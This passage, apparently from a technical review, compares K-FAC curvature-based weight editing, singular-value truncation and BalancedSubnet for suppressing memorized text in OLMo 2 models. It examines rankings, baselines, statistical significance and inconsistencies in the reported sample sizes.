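*Optimal Brain Damage* and *EigenDamage* aim to shrink networks, so they look for the deletions that do the least harm. An edit meant to stop recitation has to greatly reduce the model's ability to recite memorized text while doing little harm to its other abilities. A way of ranking deletions that is better for shrinking a network may therefore be worse for removing memorized text.

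The pair (2, 2) in the example has low curvature and a large coefficient. In a model trained with weight decay, a large coefficient suggests that the pair helped the model fit some of the data. The low curvature means that most text hardly depends on it. A few memorized passages would produce this pattern, but so would a rarely needed fact or a remnant of the random initial weights. If (2, 2) does serve memorized text, the K-FAC edit correctly deletes it first. Ranking pairs by how much their deletion would raise the loss would instead remove the two small coefficients first, which might barely reduce recitation.

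On the other hand, ranking pairs by predicted damage could delete many more pairs than the K-FAC edit for the same total predicted damage. Some of those extra pairs may help the model recite memorized text. The large coefficients that the K-FAC edit deletes may also cause much of the rise in perplexity. Deciding between the two rankings would require applying both to the same matrices and comparing how much recitation remains at equal perplexity.

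The code and instructions in omrifahn's Hugging Face project, *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, are meant to reproduce the edit on a one-billion-parameter model and test λᵢμⱼ|Cᵢⱼ|² as an alternative ranking. The project's overview lists only expected results taken from the original paper, so it provides no evidence for either ranking yet.

The reproduction also differs from the original in two ways. The instructions specify a model from the earlier OLMo family instead of OLMo 2. The original paper does not state which layers were edited in the smaller model, so omrifahn chose layers 11 to 13 of 16, which are at about the same relative depth as layers 23 to 25 of 32. A poor result could therefore be due to the model or the layers rather than the ranking.

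The plan keeps the threshold ρ at 60% for the one-billion-parameter model, but the same ρ can produce edits of different strength under the two rankings. In the two-by-two example, the values of λᵢμⱼCᵢⱼ² are 12, 0.27, 0.08 and 2, which add up to 14.35. At ρ = 0.9, the alternative ranking keeps (1, 1) and (2, 2) and deletes the other two pairs, with a predicted loss increase of 0.175. The original ranking deletes only (2, 2), but the predicted loss increase is 1.

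### Singular-value truncation

Truncation splits up the same matrix by singular value decomposition:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0.

Here σᵢ is the singular value of the i-th term, vᵢ its input direction and uᵢ its output direction. These vectors are generally not the eigenvectors of A and G. Truncation keeps only the first r terms. The new matrix has rank r, so its outputs are all combinations of r independent directions.

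By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, no matrix of rank r or lower is closer to W than the truncated matrix. For an input of length 1, the truncated matrix's output differs from the original output by at most σᵣ₊₁, the largest singular value dropped, and no other matrix of rank r or lower can guarantee a smaller error. Among matrices of rank r or lower, the truncated matrix also minimizes the sum of the squared changes to the weights, which equals the sum of the squares of the dropped singular values.

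Truncation uses only W, so it needs no text, gradients or curvature estimate. However, it measures closeness by the change in the weights, which treats every input direction as equally important. Keeping the weights close would also keep the outputs close on average if inputs were spread evenly in all directions, but real inputs are concentrated in some directions, and the loss is more sensitive to some outputs than to others. Wang and colleagues point out that their method takes the loss into account, whereas ordinary low-rank approximation minimizes only the change to the weights.

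In the two-by-two example, the singular values are about 2.06 and 0.94. Truncating to rank 1 turns C into roughly

[[0.11, 0.43], [0.50, 1.95]].

Truncation to rank 1 leaves the coefficient of 2 almost unchanged and nearly removes the coefficient of 1, which has by far the highest curvature. The K-FAC edit with ρ = 0.6 also leaves a matrix of rank 1, but it keeps the coefficient of 1 and deletes everything else. Truncation changes the weights less (a distance of 0.94, compared with 2.03 for the K-FAC edit), but its predicted increase in loss is about four times as large (4.9 compared with 1.2).

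### LASER

Truncating a single matrix in a trained language model can improve the model's answers. *The Truth is in There* (Sharma, Ash and Misra, 2023) calls this layer-selective rank reduction, or LASER. Each edit is defined by a type of matrix, a layer, and the fraction of the maximum rank to keep. The researchers try many combinations and choose the one that does best on a sample of questions with known answers, so choosing an edit requires data even though truncation itself doesn't.

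The main test used GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model with public training data, and CounterFact, a set of questions about facts such as a person's mother tongue. The best single edit raised accuracy from 13.1% to 24.0%. Reducing the first MLP matrix, which plays a role similar to that of the gate and up projections in OLMo 2, raised perplexity on the model's training data only slightly, from 4.8 to 5.0. Truncating MLP matrices did harm in early layers and helped from about layer 20 of 27 onwards.

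The improvement on CounterFact is not typical of what truncation does to a language model. On the same questions, Llama 2, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, improved only from 35.6% to 37.6%. On HotPotQA, which requires longer answers, GPT-J's accuracy went from 19.6% to 19.5%.

### How strongly did Merullo and colleagues truncate?

Merullo and colleagues truncated all three MLP matrices in layer 21. They give "pruning ratios" of 50% for the gate projection and 0.5% for the up and down projections, but don't define whether a ratio is the share of singular values removed or the share kept. The gate projection keeps half of its singular values either way. Each matrix has 4,096 singular values, so the up and down projections either lost only their smallest 20 or so and hardly changed, or kept only their largest 20 or so.

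A pruning ratio normally means the share removed, but the size of the effect suggests that here it means the share kept. The truncation raised perplexity by 18%, from 19.04 to 22.49. Sharma and colleagues found that performance often did not suffer until they had removed well over 90% of a matrix's components, so removing half of one matrix and almost nothing from two others would probably not have done this much damage. LASER also states its settings as the fraction kept. The released code could show which meaning is correct.

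In the language model, the researchers truncated layer 21 but applied the K-FAC edit to layers 23 to 25, so a difference between the results could come from the choice of layers as much as from the ranking. The vision experiments are a cleaner comparison because the researchers truncated the same layers they edited with K-FAC, keeping 5% of the singular values.

### What do the small singular values hold?

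Truncation can work against recitation only if memorized text depends mainly on the terms with small singular values. Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024) give one reason to expect this in *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*. They tracked singular values during training in many kinds of network and found that the large ones grew disproportionately, which concentrated each matrix in fewer directions. Weight decay strengthened the effect. The thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), which includes this study as a chapter, describes the uneven growth as part of a consistent bias in networks for images, speech and language.

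Yunis and colleagues measured this concentration by the effective rank. They divided each singular value by the sum of them all to get shares pᵢ, then computed the entropy −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is high when many singular values are of similar size and low when a few dominate. Networks trained on images with random labels, which they could fit only by memorizing, ended up with a much higher effective rank than networks trained on the true labels.

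So memorization seems to use more directions than learning a general rule does. In a network that does both, the memorized examples could plausibly be stored in the additional, weaker directions. But the experiment only compares whole networks with one another, so it does not show that the smallest singular values within a single network belong to the memorized examples.

Small singular values may also hold nothing that the network learned. Thamm (2024), in *Random Matrix Theory Analysis of Neural Network Weight Matrices*, compared the singular values of image classifiers' weight matrices with those predicted for random matrices. Most still matched the prediction after training, with clear deviations only among the largest. In such a network, truncation would mostly remove leftover randomness.

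The most direct evidence for language models comes from LASER, and it is mixed. Sharma and colleagues took questions that GPT-J answered correctly only after truncation, and ran the model on them using only the small terms of the edited matrix. The model produced either very common words, such as "the" and "of", or wrong answers of the right kind. The researchers suggest that the small terms often hold competing answers, which combine with the correct one to produce a generic response. If so, the small terms do contain learned material.

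However, most of the facts that became accessible after truncation appear rarely in the training data. If the terms with small singular values were the main store for rare material, removing them should have made those facts harder to recall. The LASER experiments tested only the recall of facts, not the recitation of passages, but they still don't support the simple idea that common material is stored in the terms with large singular values and rare material in those with small ones.

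The activation ratios for OLMo 2 also suggest that the effect of truncation depends on the layer, and that truncating the last layer would have kept the wrong part of the weights. Merullo and colleagues got their best truncation results at layer 21, which is close to the only place where the gate projection's singular vectors separated the two kinds of text.

### When would the two edits agree?

Merullo and colleagues suggest that truncation works because the singular vectors happen to line up with directions of high and low curvature. Their argument concerns the input side. If W responds most strongly to the main directions of its input activations, then its leading singular vectors vᵢ match the leading eigenvectors of A, and dropping small singular values removes its response to directions that inputs seldom take.

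For the two edits to agree fully, the output directions must match as well. If every vᵢ is an eigenvector of A and every uᵢ is an eigenvector of G, then C has one singular value in each row and column and zeros everywhere else. Both edits then select from the same pieces, but to agree they must also rank those pieces in the same order, so that a larger singular value always goes with a higher curvature.

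The two-by-two example shows why the order matters. Its off-diagonal coefficients are small, so the singular vectors lie within about 15 degrees of the eigenvectors, and the two edits work with nearly the same pieces. But the strongest amplification occurs in the pair with the lowest curvature, so singular-value truncation keeps roughly the piece that the K-FAC edit removes.

We have some reason to expect alignment in a trained model. Under plain gradient descent, each step changes W by a multiple of gaᵀ, averaged over a batch of text, so W grows mainly along input directions that occur often. Weight decay shrinks it along the others. Both effects should make W more sensitive to the main directions of the activations.

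However, Yunis and colleagues computed the overlap |uᵢ · vᵢ′| between the singular vectors of consecutive matrices and found that larger networks often departed from the assumption, common in theories of simplified networks, that the output directions of one matrix match the input directions of the next. In OLMo 2, the singular vectors separated memorized from ordinary text in a less orderly way than the K-FAC eigenvectors did, which suggests that the two sets of directions did not match closely and in the same order.

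Merullo and colleagues did not test the alignment directly, but write that their results "empirically support this interpretation". The support is weak, because two unrelated kinds of damage could have similar effects on recitation. Truncation and the K-FAC edit suppressed the main set of memorized passages about equally well, but in different layers. A direct test would take little compute, since A and G are already available for the edited layers. The overlaps between the singular vectors of W and the eigenvectors of A and G would show how closely the directions match, and comparing each σᵢ with the corresponding curvature would show whether their order matches.

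### Does the K-FAC edit preserve full rank?

Truncation lowers the rank of a matrix. Merullo and colleagues write that their K-FAC edits, by contrast, "retain full rank", and they link this to the quality of the edited models' text. Truncation removes an input direction together with its output direction, whereas the K-FAC edit deletes individual pairs of input and output directions, so it can cut an input direction's links to some outputs while keeping its links to others.

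But the K-FAC edit can reduce a matrix's rank. In the two-by-two example, setting ρ = 0.9 leaves [[1, 0.2], [0.3, 0]], which still has rank 2, while setting ρ = 0.6 leaves only one nonzero coefficient, so the rank falls to 1.

The same can happen in a large matrix. Because the eigenvalues run from largest to smallest, the edit can keep the pair (i, j) only if it also keeps every pair whose i and j are no larger. The surviving coefficients therefore form a staircase in one corner of C. For a gate projection to keep its maximum rank of 4,096, the staircase must include every pair for which i + j is at most 4,097, which is about 8.4 million pairs, or 18.6% of the total. If the eigenvalues were 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, as in the earlier illustration, only 89,000 pairs would survive, and the rank could be no higher than about 200.

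Whether the edited OLMo 2 matrices have full rank depends on how steeply their eigenvalues fall, which the published settings don't show. Counting the surviving pairs or computing the rank of the six edited matrices would answer the question.

The difference in text quality may have another cause. Merullo and colleagues note that low-rank truncation can make a model write incoherently or drop function words, such as articles and prepositions. They saw two examples of this after truncation and none after the K-FAC edit, and suggest that a truncated model may need some further training. In GPT-J, the small terms of a matrix often produced function words, so truncation might remove part of what a model needs to write them. The K-FAC edit ranks directions by how much ordinary text depends on them. Function words occur in almost every sentence, so the directions that support them should have high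 curvature and survive the edit, whatever the rank of the matrix.

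## What is the baseline method, BalancedSubnet, and how strong is it?

Merullo and colleagues compare both of their edits with BalancedSubnet (BSN), a method that uses examples to learn which individual weights to set to zero. *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (ICLR 2025) ranked BSN above 16 other methods for reducing memorization. But if BSN performs much worse when other researchers use it, outperforming it may be only weak evidence that the edits work well.

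### TinyMem and the comparison of 17 methods

Three of the 17 methods are regularizers, which alter training so that the model memorizes less. Another three fine-tune the finished model by training it further on selected data. The other 11 are unlearning methods that look for the neurons or weights behind memorized sequences and set them to zero. Five of those, including BSN, were new.

Testing so many methods requires models that take little compute and contain known memorized text, so *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* introduces TinyMem, a set of models trained for this purpose. They have between 418,000 and 9.6 million weights, according to the paper's appendix. Some are trained on number sequences, such as repeated multiplication by 7 modulo 20,134, and others on Wikipedia.

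To make the models memorize, the researchers corrupted a small part of the training data with noise or a backdoor. Noise changes randomly chosen tokens to a neighbouring value, so 8, 10, 12 might become 8, 10, 11. No general rule predicts the altered tokens, so a model can reproduce them only by memorizing them. The researchers altered 1,000 sequences, prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of the clean version, and checked whether its next 50 tokens matched the altered version exactly. In the Wikipedia data, the altered sequences appeared 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 times, with 250 sequences at each frequency. A set like this could also test whether the K-FAC edit works better on rare passages than on frequent ones.

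A backdoor is a trigger after which the model should repeat one fixed token to the end of the sequence. A model can learn this rule without memorizing any passage, and the researchers tested the number models' backdoors on sequences held out of training. The backdoor results are therefore weaker evidence about recitation than the noise results.

The table gives results for four-layer models, averaged over three training runs. Each cell shows the share of corrupted sequences that the model still reproduced, followed by its accuracy (for number models) or perplexity (for text models).

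| Method | Numbers, noise | Numbers, backdoor | Text, noise | Text, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 34.73% / 96.98% | 99.50% / 96.97% | 13.06% / 56.87 | 100% / 63.15 |
| Fine-tuning on uncorrupted data | 0% / 96.98% | 5.17% / 96.99% | 0% / 51.74 | 0% / 57.59 |
| Subnet (BSN without a retain set) | 0.82% / 92.83% | 1.10% / 61.63% | 0% / 60.44 | 96.83% / 109.78 |
| BSN | 0.06% / 96.11% | 0% / 96.79% | 0% / 57.18 | 0% / 71.86 |

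BSN's lead was largest on the text backdoor, where the other ten unlearning methods left at least 93% of the responses in place. It was only slightly ahead on text with noise, the test closest to recitation, where eight of the eleven methods reduced memorization to zero. One of them, which deletes whole neurons, did so at a perplexity of 57.29, almost the same as BSN's.

Fine-tuning on uncorrupted data did at least as well as BalancedSubnet in three of the four settings, and it lowered the perplexity of both text models. The researchers rejected it because it took between 4 and 39 times as long. They did not try it on larger models, so it is unknown whether its advantage in quality holds there. Regularizers succeeded in only one of twelve combinations of method and setting, with about four extra hours of training.

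### How BSN chooses which weights to delete

BSN needs a forget set and a retain set. It leaves every surviving weight at its original value, so the edit consists entirely of a mask, which marks each weight as kept or deleted. The steps are:

1. Give every weight a random score.
2. In each layer, set the weights with the largest scores (ignoring the sign) to zero. The sparsity ratio determines what share of the weights this is.
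3. Run a mixed batch of forget-set and retain-set sequences through the masked model, and compute the loss on each.
4. Combine the losses into one objective, w · L_retain − (1 − w) · L_forget, where w is the loss weight.
5. Adjust the scores in the direction that lowers the objective. Restore the deleted weights and return to step 2.
6. After a set number of passes through the data, called epochs, delete the weights with the largest scores for good.

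Because of the minus sign, the objective falls when the model predicts the forget set worse and rises when it predicts the retain set worse. Step 5 is difficult because a small change in a score usually leaves the mask unchanged, so the true slope is zero almost everywhere. BSN uses a standard workaround, the straight-through estimator, which applies the all-or-nothing mask when computing the loss but computes the slope as if the mask changed smoothly with the scores.

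Suppose deleting weight A would raise the forget loss by 2 and the retain loss by 0.1, while deleting weight B would raise them by 2.5 and 2. With w = 0.7, deleting A changes the objective by 0.7 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 2 = −0.53, which is an improvement. Deleting B changes it by 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2.5 = +0.65, so BSN should keep B. With w = 0.5, deleting B would change the objective by −0.25 and also count as an improvement. A higher loss weight w therefore protects ordinary text more, but leaves in place some weights that help recitation.

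The unbalanced method, Subnet, corresponds to w = 0. It uses only the forget loss, so it would select B over A despite the harm to other text. In the number models with a backdoor, Subnet reduced accuracy from 97% to 62%, while BSN hardly changed it.

Unlike the loss weight, the sparsity ratio fixes how many weights BSN must delete. If the ratio is too small, even the best choice of weights may leave most recitation intact. If it is too large, BSN has to delete weights that are necessary for ordinary text, regardless of the loss weight.

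The forget loss also has no upper limit, so BSN can keep making the model's predictions worse after recitation has stopped. For example, raising the loss from 5 to 10 improves the objective as much as raising it from 0 to 5, even if the model had already stopped reciting at 5. Merullo and colleagues report that their BSN-edited model responded mostly with nonsense to memorized prefixes, and sometimes to ordinary text. They attribute the nonsense to this kind of objective.

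*Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* describes BSN's weight selection inconsistently. The pseudocode picks the top-scoring weights separately in each layer, as in step 2, but the appendix attributes part of BSN's success to ranking weights across the whole model. Which method the code uses could matter to anyone reimplementing BSN, because a fixed share per layer forces deletions even in layers that contribute little to recitation.

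### Pythia, and a re-test in 2026

The same researchers then tried eight of the unlearning methods on two Pythia models, with 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights. For each model, they used 505 sequences that earlier work had identified as memorized, testing each with a 32-token prefix and a 40-token suffix. They seem to have used the same sequences to train the mask and to measure the result, so the figures measure how well BSN suppresses its chosen targets and are little evidence of its effect on other memorized text.

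On the smaller model, BalancedSubnet reduced recitation from 53.47% to 9.11% and raised perplexity by about 5%. On the larger model, it reduced recitation from 89.31% to 6.53% and raised perplexity by about 17%. Subnet reduced recitation on the smaller model about as much, to 9.90%, but raised perplexity by 37%. The slowest method, which deletes one weight at a time, reduced recitation on the larger model to 1.39%, but it raised perplexity by 78% and took ten hours, compared with four minutes for BalancedSubnet.

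Zhang and colleagues included BSN in a 2026 comparison with their own method, Gated Subspace Steering (GSS), and got very different results. GSS acts while the model generates text. At each token, it measures how far the vector at one layer points along a "probe" direction. If this passes a threshold, GSS shifts the vector along a second direction chosen to make memorized continuations less likely. Like an output filter, it leaves the weights unchanged.

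The last column of the table below adds the percentage change in recitation to the percentage change in perplexity. The original paper used this sum, where lower is better, to choose its best settings.

| Model | Source of BSN result | Recitation | Perplexity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* | 53.47% → 9.11% | 21.98 → 23.02 | −78.2 |
| Pythia 2.8B | Zhang and colleagues | 52.87% → 5.94% | 21.75 → 31.52 | −43.8 |
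| Pythia 6.9B | *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* | 89.31% → 6.53% | 19.46 → 22.73 | −75.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Zhang and colleagues | 89.31% → 86.73% | 19.46 → 17.15 | −14.8 |

On the smaller model, the re-tested BalancedSubnet suppressed slightly more text but did far more damage. On the larger model, it did almost nothing. The percentages correspond to the model reciting 451 of 505 sequences before the edit and 438 after.

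Tuning could explain both results. Deleting too many weights, or giving the retain set too little weight in the loss, would produce the damage on the smaller model, and deleting too few weights would produce the failure on the larger one. The original researchers tried every combination of eight sparsity ratios, three numbers of epochs and three loss weights, which made 72 for each model. Under their selection rule, neither of the re-test's results would have beaten the settings they found. The re-test's other baselines also suggest weaker tuning. On the number model with noise, accuracy after fine-tuning on uncorrupted data was 73.22%, compared with 96.98% in the original.

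BSN's perplexity of 17.15 is also suspicious because deleting weights should not normally lower a model's perplexity by 12%, from 19.46 to 17.15. Learning a mask is a form of training, so BSN's retain set could in principle help, but that would not explain why Subnet, which has no retain set, scored 17.16, or why three other methods also scored below 19.46. A simpler explanation is that the unedited model's perplexity was measured on a different sample of text. The table may combine old and new measurements, since the unedited model's two figures and BSN's running time of 233.42 seconds are identical to those in the original paper. If the unedited model would have scored about 17 on the newer sample, BSN barely changed its perplexity.

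Whether GSS improves on BSN depends on which BSN figures are used. GSS left 6.96% recitation at a perplexity of 29.15 on the larger model, and 6.93% at 28.26 on the smaller one. Compared with the re-tested BSN, GSS does far better on the larger model and has a lower perplexity on the smaller one. In the original figures, BSN suppresses slightly more recitation than GSS on the larger model, with about a third of the rise in perplexity. On the smaller model, BSN leaves slightly more recitation but does much less damage.

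The original figures probably make BSN look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers chose the best of 72 runs by the same measures they reported. But selection alone would be unlikely to produce a result this good if the method didn't work. The re-test is better evidence that BSN is sensitive to its settings than that it is weak.

### The version for OLMo 2

Merullo and colleagues started from the original code and masked only MLP weights. They trained BSN on half of their 1,000 memorized sequences from Dolma, the OLMo training data, and tested it on the other half. This is a harder test than the original one on Pythia, because the model has to stop reciting passages outside the forget set.

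The hyperparameter search covered sparsity ratios from 0.001 to 0.05, loss weights from 0.1 to 0.9, and 1 to 10 epochs, with and without masking the gate projections. The best settings were a sparsity ratio of 0.0015, a loss weight of 0.7, 5 epochs and a learning rate of 0.3. The learning rate applies to the scores, so it controls how quickly the ranking of the weights changes, not how far the weights move.

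A ratio of 0.0015 means deleting 0.15% of the weights, whereas Subnet and BSN deleted roughly 2–10% on Pythia. If the ratio applies to the MLP weights in all 32 layers of the 7B model, BSN deleted about 6.5 million weights, or 4.3 million excluding the gate projections. The K-FAC edit, by contrast, rewrites six matrices that hold 270 million weights.

Given the difference from Pythia, the search may have missed better settings, more likely at low ratios than at high ones. The best ratio, 0.0015, was close to the smallest one tried, while the original grid went down to 0.00001. The search also stopped at 0.05, while the original grid went up to 0.3, but going higher would probably not have helped if the larger ratios in the search already did worse than 0.0015.

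Merullo and colleagues seem to have tuned BSN reasonably well. It left 6.0% strict matches on the held-out Dolma sequences and raised perplexity by 24%. Its score under the original selection rule is therefore about −70, which is close to the original Pythia results and much better than either result in the re-test. The scores are only roughly comparable because the models, texts and prefix lengths all differ, but they don't suggest that the baseline was badly weakened.

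### What else could serve as a comparison?

BSN is one possible reference point, and others would help answer different questions. The simplest is the unedited model, which shows how much text the model recited and how capable it was before editing. It scores almost 100% on a set of memorized sequences because researchers choose sequences that it recites. Almost any change to the weights will lower that score, including changes unrelated to memorization.

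Retraining a model without the forget set would show how often it completes those passages without having seen them, and how well it performs without that text. *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* calls retraining a large model for every removal request impractical. Retraining a TinyMem model with a few million weights would be easy, but the paper's tables include no retrained model.

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by changing all the weights to raise the loss on the forget set. BSN has the same goal, but it can only set weights to zero, and it uses a retain set. Comparing the two would show how much those restrictions protect the model's other abilities. Zhang and colleagues tried gradient ascent on small Qwen and Llama models that they had fine-tuned on mathematics problems or dialogues. On the dialogues, it reduced memorization more than GSS did but harmed performance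 more. Merullo and colleagues quote gradient-ascent figures from earlier work by Huang, Yang and Potts in one robustness test, but not in their main comparison.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a gentler form of gradient ascent. It treats each memorized passage as an answer to avoid, and pushes less hard as the passage becomes less likely. If r is the passage's probability under the edited model divided by its probability under a frozen copy of the original, NPO multiplies the gradient-ascent step by

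2rᵝ / (1 + rᵝ).

The factor starts at 1, when r = 1. With β = 0.1, the value Zhang and colleagues used, it falls to about 0.02 once the passage is 10²⁰ times less likely. BSN has no such factor, so comparing it with NPO would help show how much of BSN's damage comes from raising the forget loss without limit.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests on TinyMem, NPO stopped almost all memorization, but accuracy on the number model with noise fell from 97% to 27%, and perplexity on the text model with noise rose from 58 to 229. Almost any method would look good next to these results, so they are not a useful comparison. Since NPO is meant to avoid this kind of collapse, its settings may again be at fault.

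None of these methods shows whether it matters which weights an edit deletes. The natural test is to compare the edit with deleting the same number of weights at random from the same layers. This control is important because modest damage spread across the whole model could also cause a large fall in strict matches on long passages. If such damage gave every token an independent 5% chance of being wrong, a model would complete a 48-token suffix perfectly only 0.95⁴⁸ ≈ 8.5% of the time, compared with 66% for an 8-token suffix.

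Zhang and colleagues ran a similar control for GSS, computing its directions from random token positions instead of those that looked memorized. On the number model with noise, recitation still fell from about 35% to 18%, with almost no loss of accuracy. Using the positions that looked memorized reduced recitation to zero, so the selection mattered, but almost half of the reduction did not depend on it.

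The original study's 17 methods and the three edits that Merullo and colleagues compare do not include random pruning. A fair test would need two versions of it. The first would delete as many random weights as BSN deletes, which would directly test BSN's choice of weights, but randomly deleting only 0.15% might hardly affect the model. The second would delete random weights until perplexity matched that of the BSN-edited model, which would show how much recitation survives the same amount of general damage.

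Magnitude pruning, which deletes the smallest weights, would add a baseline that ranks weights without data. If it suppressed recitation as well as BSN at equal perplexity, BSN's forget set and learned scores would have contributed little. It would also be a useful check on the K-FAC edit.

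## Which method suppresses memorized text best, and is the comparison fair?

Merullo and colleagues applied the K-FAC edit, singular-value truncation and BSN to two OLMo 2 models, with seven billion and one billion weights, and counted how many memorized passages each edited model still reproduced. The three methods performed similarly on web text, but on famous quotations, the K-FAC edit and truncation suppressed far more than BSN did.

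To find the web passages, the researchers searched Dolma, the OLMo training data. They gave the model a 64-token prefix together with the true suffix and checked whether its top prediction was correct at each of the 48 suffix positions. If every prediction is correct, the model will also produce the suffix under greedy decoding, so one pass replaces 48 steps of generation. For the larger model, they kept 1,000 sequences and split them in half. They used one half as BSN's forget set and to choose the K-FAC edit's settings. According to the paper's appendix, the other half was for the final comparison. For the smaller model, they found 650 sequences and set aside 125 for testing.

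The second test set has 512 historical quotations, and the model has to supply the last eight tokens of each. No method used these quotations in training or tuning.

Any edit can suppress more text by doing more damage, so the researchers chose settings that gave the three edited 7B models similar perplexity.

| Model | Edit | Dolma strict / loose | Quotations strict / loose | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
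| 7B | Unedited | 99.9% / 100% | 99.9% / 100% | 19.04 |
| 7B | BSN | 6.0% / 11.0% | 60.0% / 79.0% | 23.59 |
| 7B | K-FAC edit | 3.4% / 8.8% | 16.1% / 23.8% | 22.84 |
| 7B | Truncation | 3.0% / 6.8% | 17.5% / 30.4% | 22.49 |
| 1B | Unedited | 98.46% / 99.38% | 98.5% / 98.95% | 23.19 |
| 1B | BSN | 3.0% / 5.0% | 57.0% / 66.0% | 25.41 |
| 1B | K-FAC edit | 2.8% / 7.2% | 27.7% / 39.9% | 26.53 |
| 1B | Truncation | 3.2% / 6.3% | 39.6% / 48.5% | 26.94 |

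### Which differences are larger than chance?

On the quotations at 7B, the K-FAC edit left 1.4 percentage points fewer strict matches than truncation. If the two results came from separate samples of 512 quotations, the standard error of that gap would be

√( 0.161 × 0.839 / 512 + 0.175 × 0.825 / 512 ) ≈ 0.023,

or 2.3 points. Chance could easily produce a gap of 1.4.

Both edits were tested on the same quotations, though, and a paired comparison can detect smaller differences. The gap is about seven quotations. If the two edited models disagreed on only those seven, with the K-FAC edit suppressing all of them, a split that uneven would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. If they disagreed on 51, with the K-FAC edit suppressing 29 and the other edit 22, the gap could easily be due to chance. Merullo and colleagues publish only the totals, so the strict scores are best treated as a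 tie.

The difference between the two edits is clearer when loose matches are counted. Truncation left 30.4% of the quotations at least 75% intact, compared with 23.8% for the K-FAC edit. The gap is 6.6 points, with a standard error of about 2.8. The model seems to get a quotation almost right more often after truncation than after the K-FAC edit.

BSN's deficit on the quotations is about 44 points, with a standard error of 2.7, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. The differences are much smaller on the Dolma passages. If the test set had 500 sequences, the edited models recited 30 (BSN), 17 (K-FAC) and 15 (truncation). The gap between BSN and the K-FAC edit is 2.6 points with a standard error of 1.3, which is borderline statistically significant.

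At 1B, the K-FAC edit clearly beats truncation on the quotations, by 11.9 points with a standard error of about 2.6, and it raises perplexity slightly less, by 14% against 16%. The comparison with BSN is less fair because BSN raised perplexity by only 10%. In their abstract, Merullo and colleagues credit their method with lower perplexity than BSN, but this holds only for the larger model. At 1B, their edit suppresses more memorized text than BSN but also raises perplexity more, so a stronger BSN edit might have closed part of the gap. Testing each method at several strengths and plotting recitation against perplexity would show how much.

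These standard errors measure only the variation from the choice of test passages. Repeating either edit would also give somewhat different results, because BSN starts from random scores and the K-FAC edit depends on a sample of text. The study doesn't report how large that variation is.

### Which sequences did the researchers test?

Some of the percentages don't fit the stated sample sizes. With 512 quotations, 82 matches would be 16.0% and 83 would be 16.2%, so 16.1% is impossible, as is 17.5%. The appendix gives two sizes for the 1B model's set of quotations, 650 and 664. A set of 664 would fit the K-FAC and truncation results for both models. The discrepancy hardly affects the conclusions, because with 664 quotations the standard error would fall only from 2.3 to 2.1 points.

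A similar discrepancy in the 1B Dolma results matters more. The unedited model's 98.46% corresponds to 640 matches out of 650, but no number of matches out of 125 gives that score. The K-FAC edit's 2.8% and truncation's 6.3% are also possible only with 650 sequences. The 1B scores therefore probably include the 525 sequences that the researchers had set aside for training and tuning. At 7B, the K-FAC and truncation scores all correspond to whole numbers out of 500, as expected if the test covered half the set.

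It is less certain which half that was. On its website, Goodfire describes the Dolma validation set as "memorized sequences that both methods had been trained on" and says it was BSN's forget set. The paper's introduction also refers to matching BSN on its "targeted forget set", but the appendix describes a held-out half.

If the appendix is right, BSN reduced recitation from nearly 100% to 6% on passages it had never seen, so it generalizes well to similar text. If the website is right, the 6% is a training score, and the K-FAC edit did slightly better than BSN on the passages BSN had been trained to suppress. The website also treats the validation set as the text used to compute the K-FAC statistics, but that text had about 20 million tokens, while the validation set's 1,000 sequences of 112 tokens total only 112,000. The appendix is therefore probably more reliable for the 7B model, and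 the released code and data splits should settle the question.

### Does the K-FAC edit work without labelled examples?

Merullo and colleagues present their edits' lack of need for "supervised training data" as an advantage. Both edits can be calculated without memorized text, but the researchers concede in a footnote that choosing which layers to edit required known memorized sequences. Goodfire acknowledges that choosing how aggressively to edit required them too. Someone starting with a new model would therefore need a set of memorized sequences for any of the three methods.

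The methods differ in how much they can learn from that set. K-FAC edits one, two or three of 32 layers, which can be chosen in 5,488 ways. With four thresholds and every combination of the three MLP matrices, there are about 154,000 possible edits, and Merullo and colleagues probably tried only a small share of them. Choosing one of these edits takes about 17 yes-or-no decisions, whereas BSN makes a separate keep-or-delete decision for each of up to 4.3 billion MLP weights. BSN can therefore fit the peculiarities of its 500 training passages much more closely, which may be one reason it transfers less well to quotations.

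"Few labels" is therefore a fairer description than "no labels". In both the paper and the website, the researchers say they hope future work can choose the layers without labels. That may be hard, because Bernstein and colleagues found that memorized and general content separate in some layers but not in others. A direct test would be to fix the relative depth and the threshold on OLMo 2 7B, apply them unchanged to a different model, and only then look at its memorized sequences. The 1B results could have served as such a test if the paper stated which layers the researchers edited.

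### Are unseen quotations a fair test of BSN?

BSN's forget set contained web text, and its objective does not reward suppressing lines from famous speeches. Scoring it on such lines therefore tests something it was not optimized to do.

The paper's appendix describes the quotations as a way to check whether methods "preserve non-target knowledge". By that standard, BSN, which kept 60% of the quotations, would be the best of the three edits, and the K-FAC edit, which kept 16.1%, would be the worst. The main text instead counts every lost quotation as a success.

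Which reading is right depends on the purpose of the edit. A developer who wants a model that rarely recites anything can't list every memorized passage in advance, so the edit must also suppress unlisted text. A developer who has to honour one author's request needs an edit that leaves other text intact. That includes historical quotations, since many are out of copyright and users who ask for one usually want the exact words. For this second purpose, the K-FAC edit suppresses far too many quotations. BSN is also imprecise, because it removed 40% of the quotations without being instructed to. Goodfire likewise describes BSN as neither strictly targeted nor consistently general.

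BSN's forget set contains only Dolma passages, so its training does little to favor edits that generalize to other memorized text. If the aim is broad suppression, a fairer comparison would include several kinds of text in that set, such as web pages, quotations and code, and test all three edits on a kind not used to build any of them, such as song lyrics. Researchers could also choose BSN's settings by how well it suppresses text outside the forget set.

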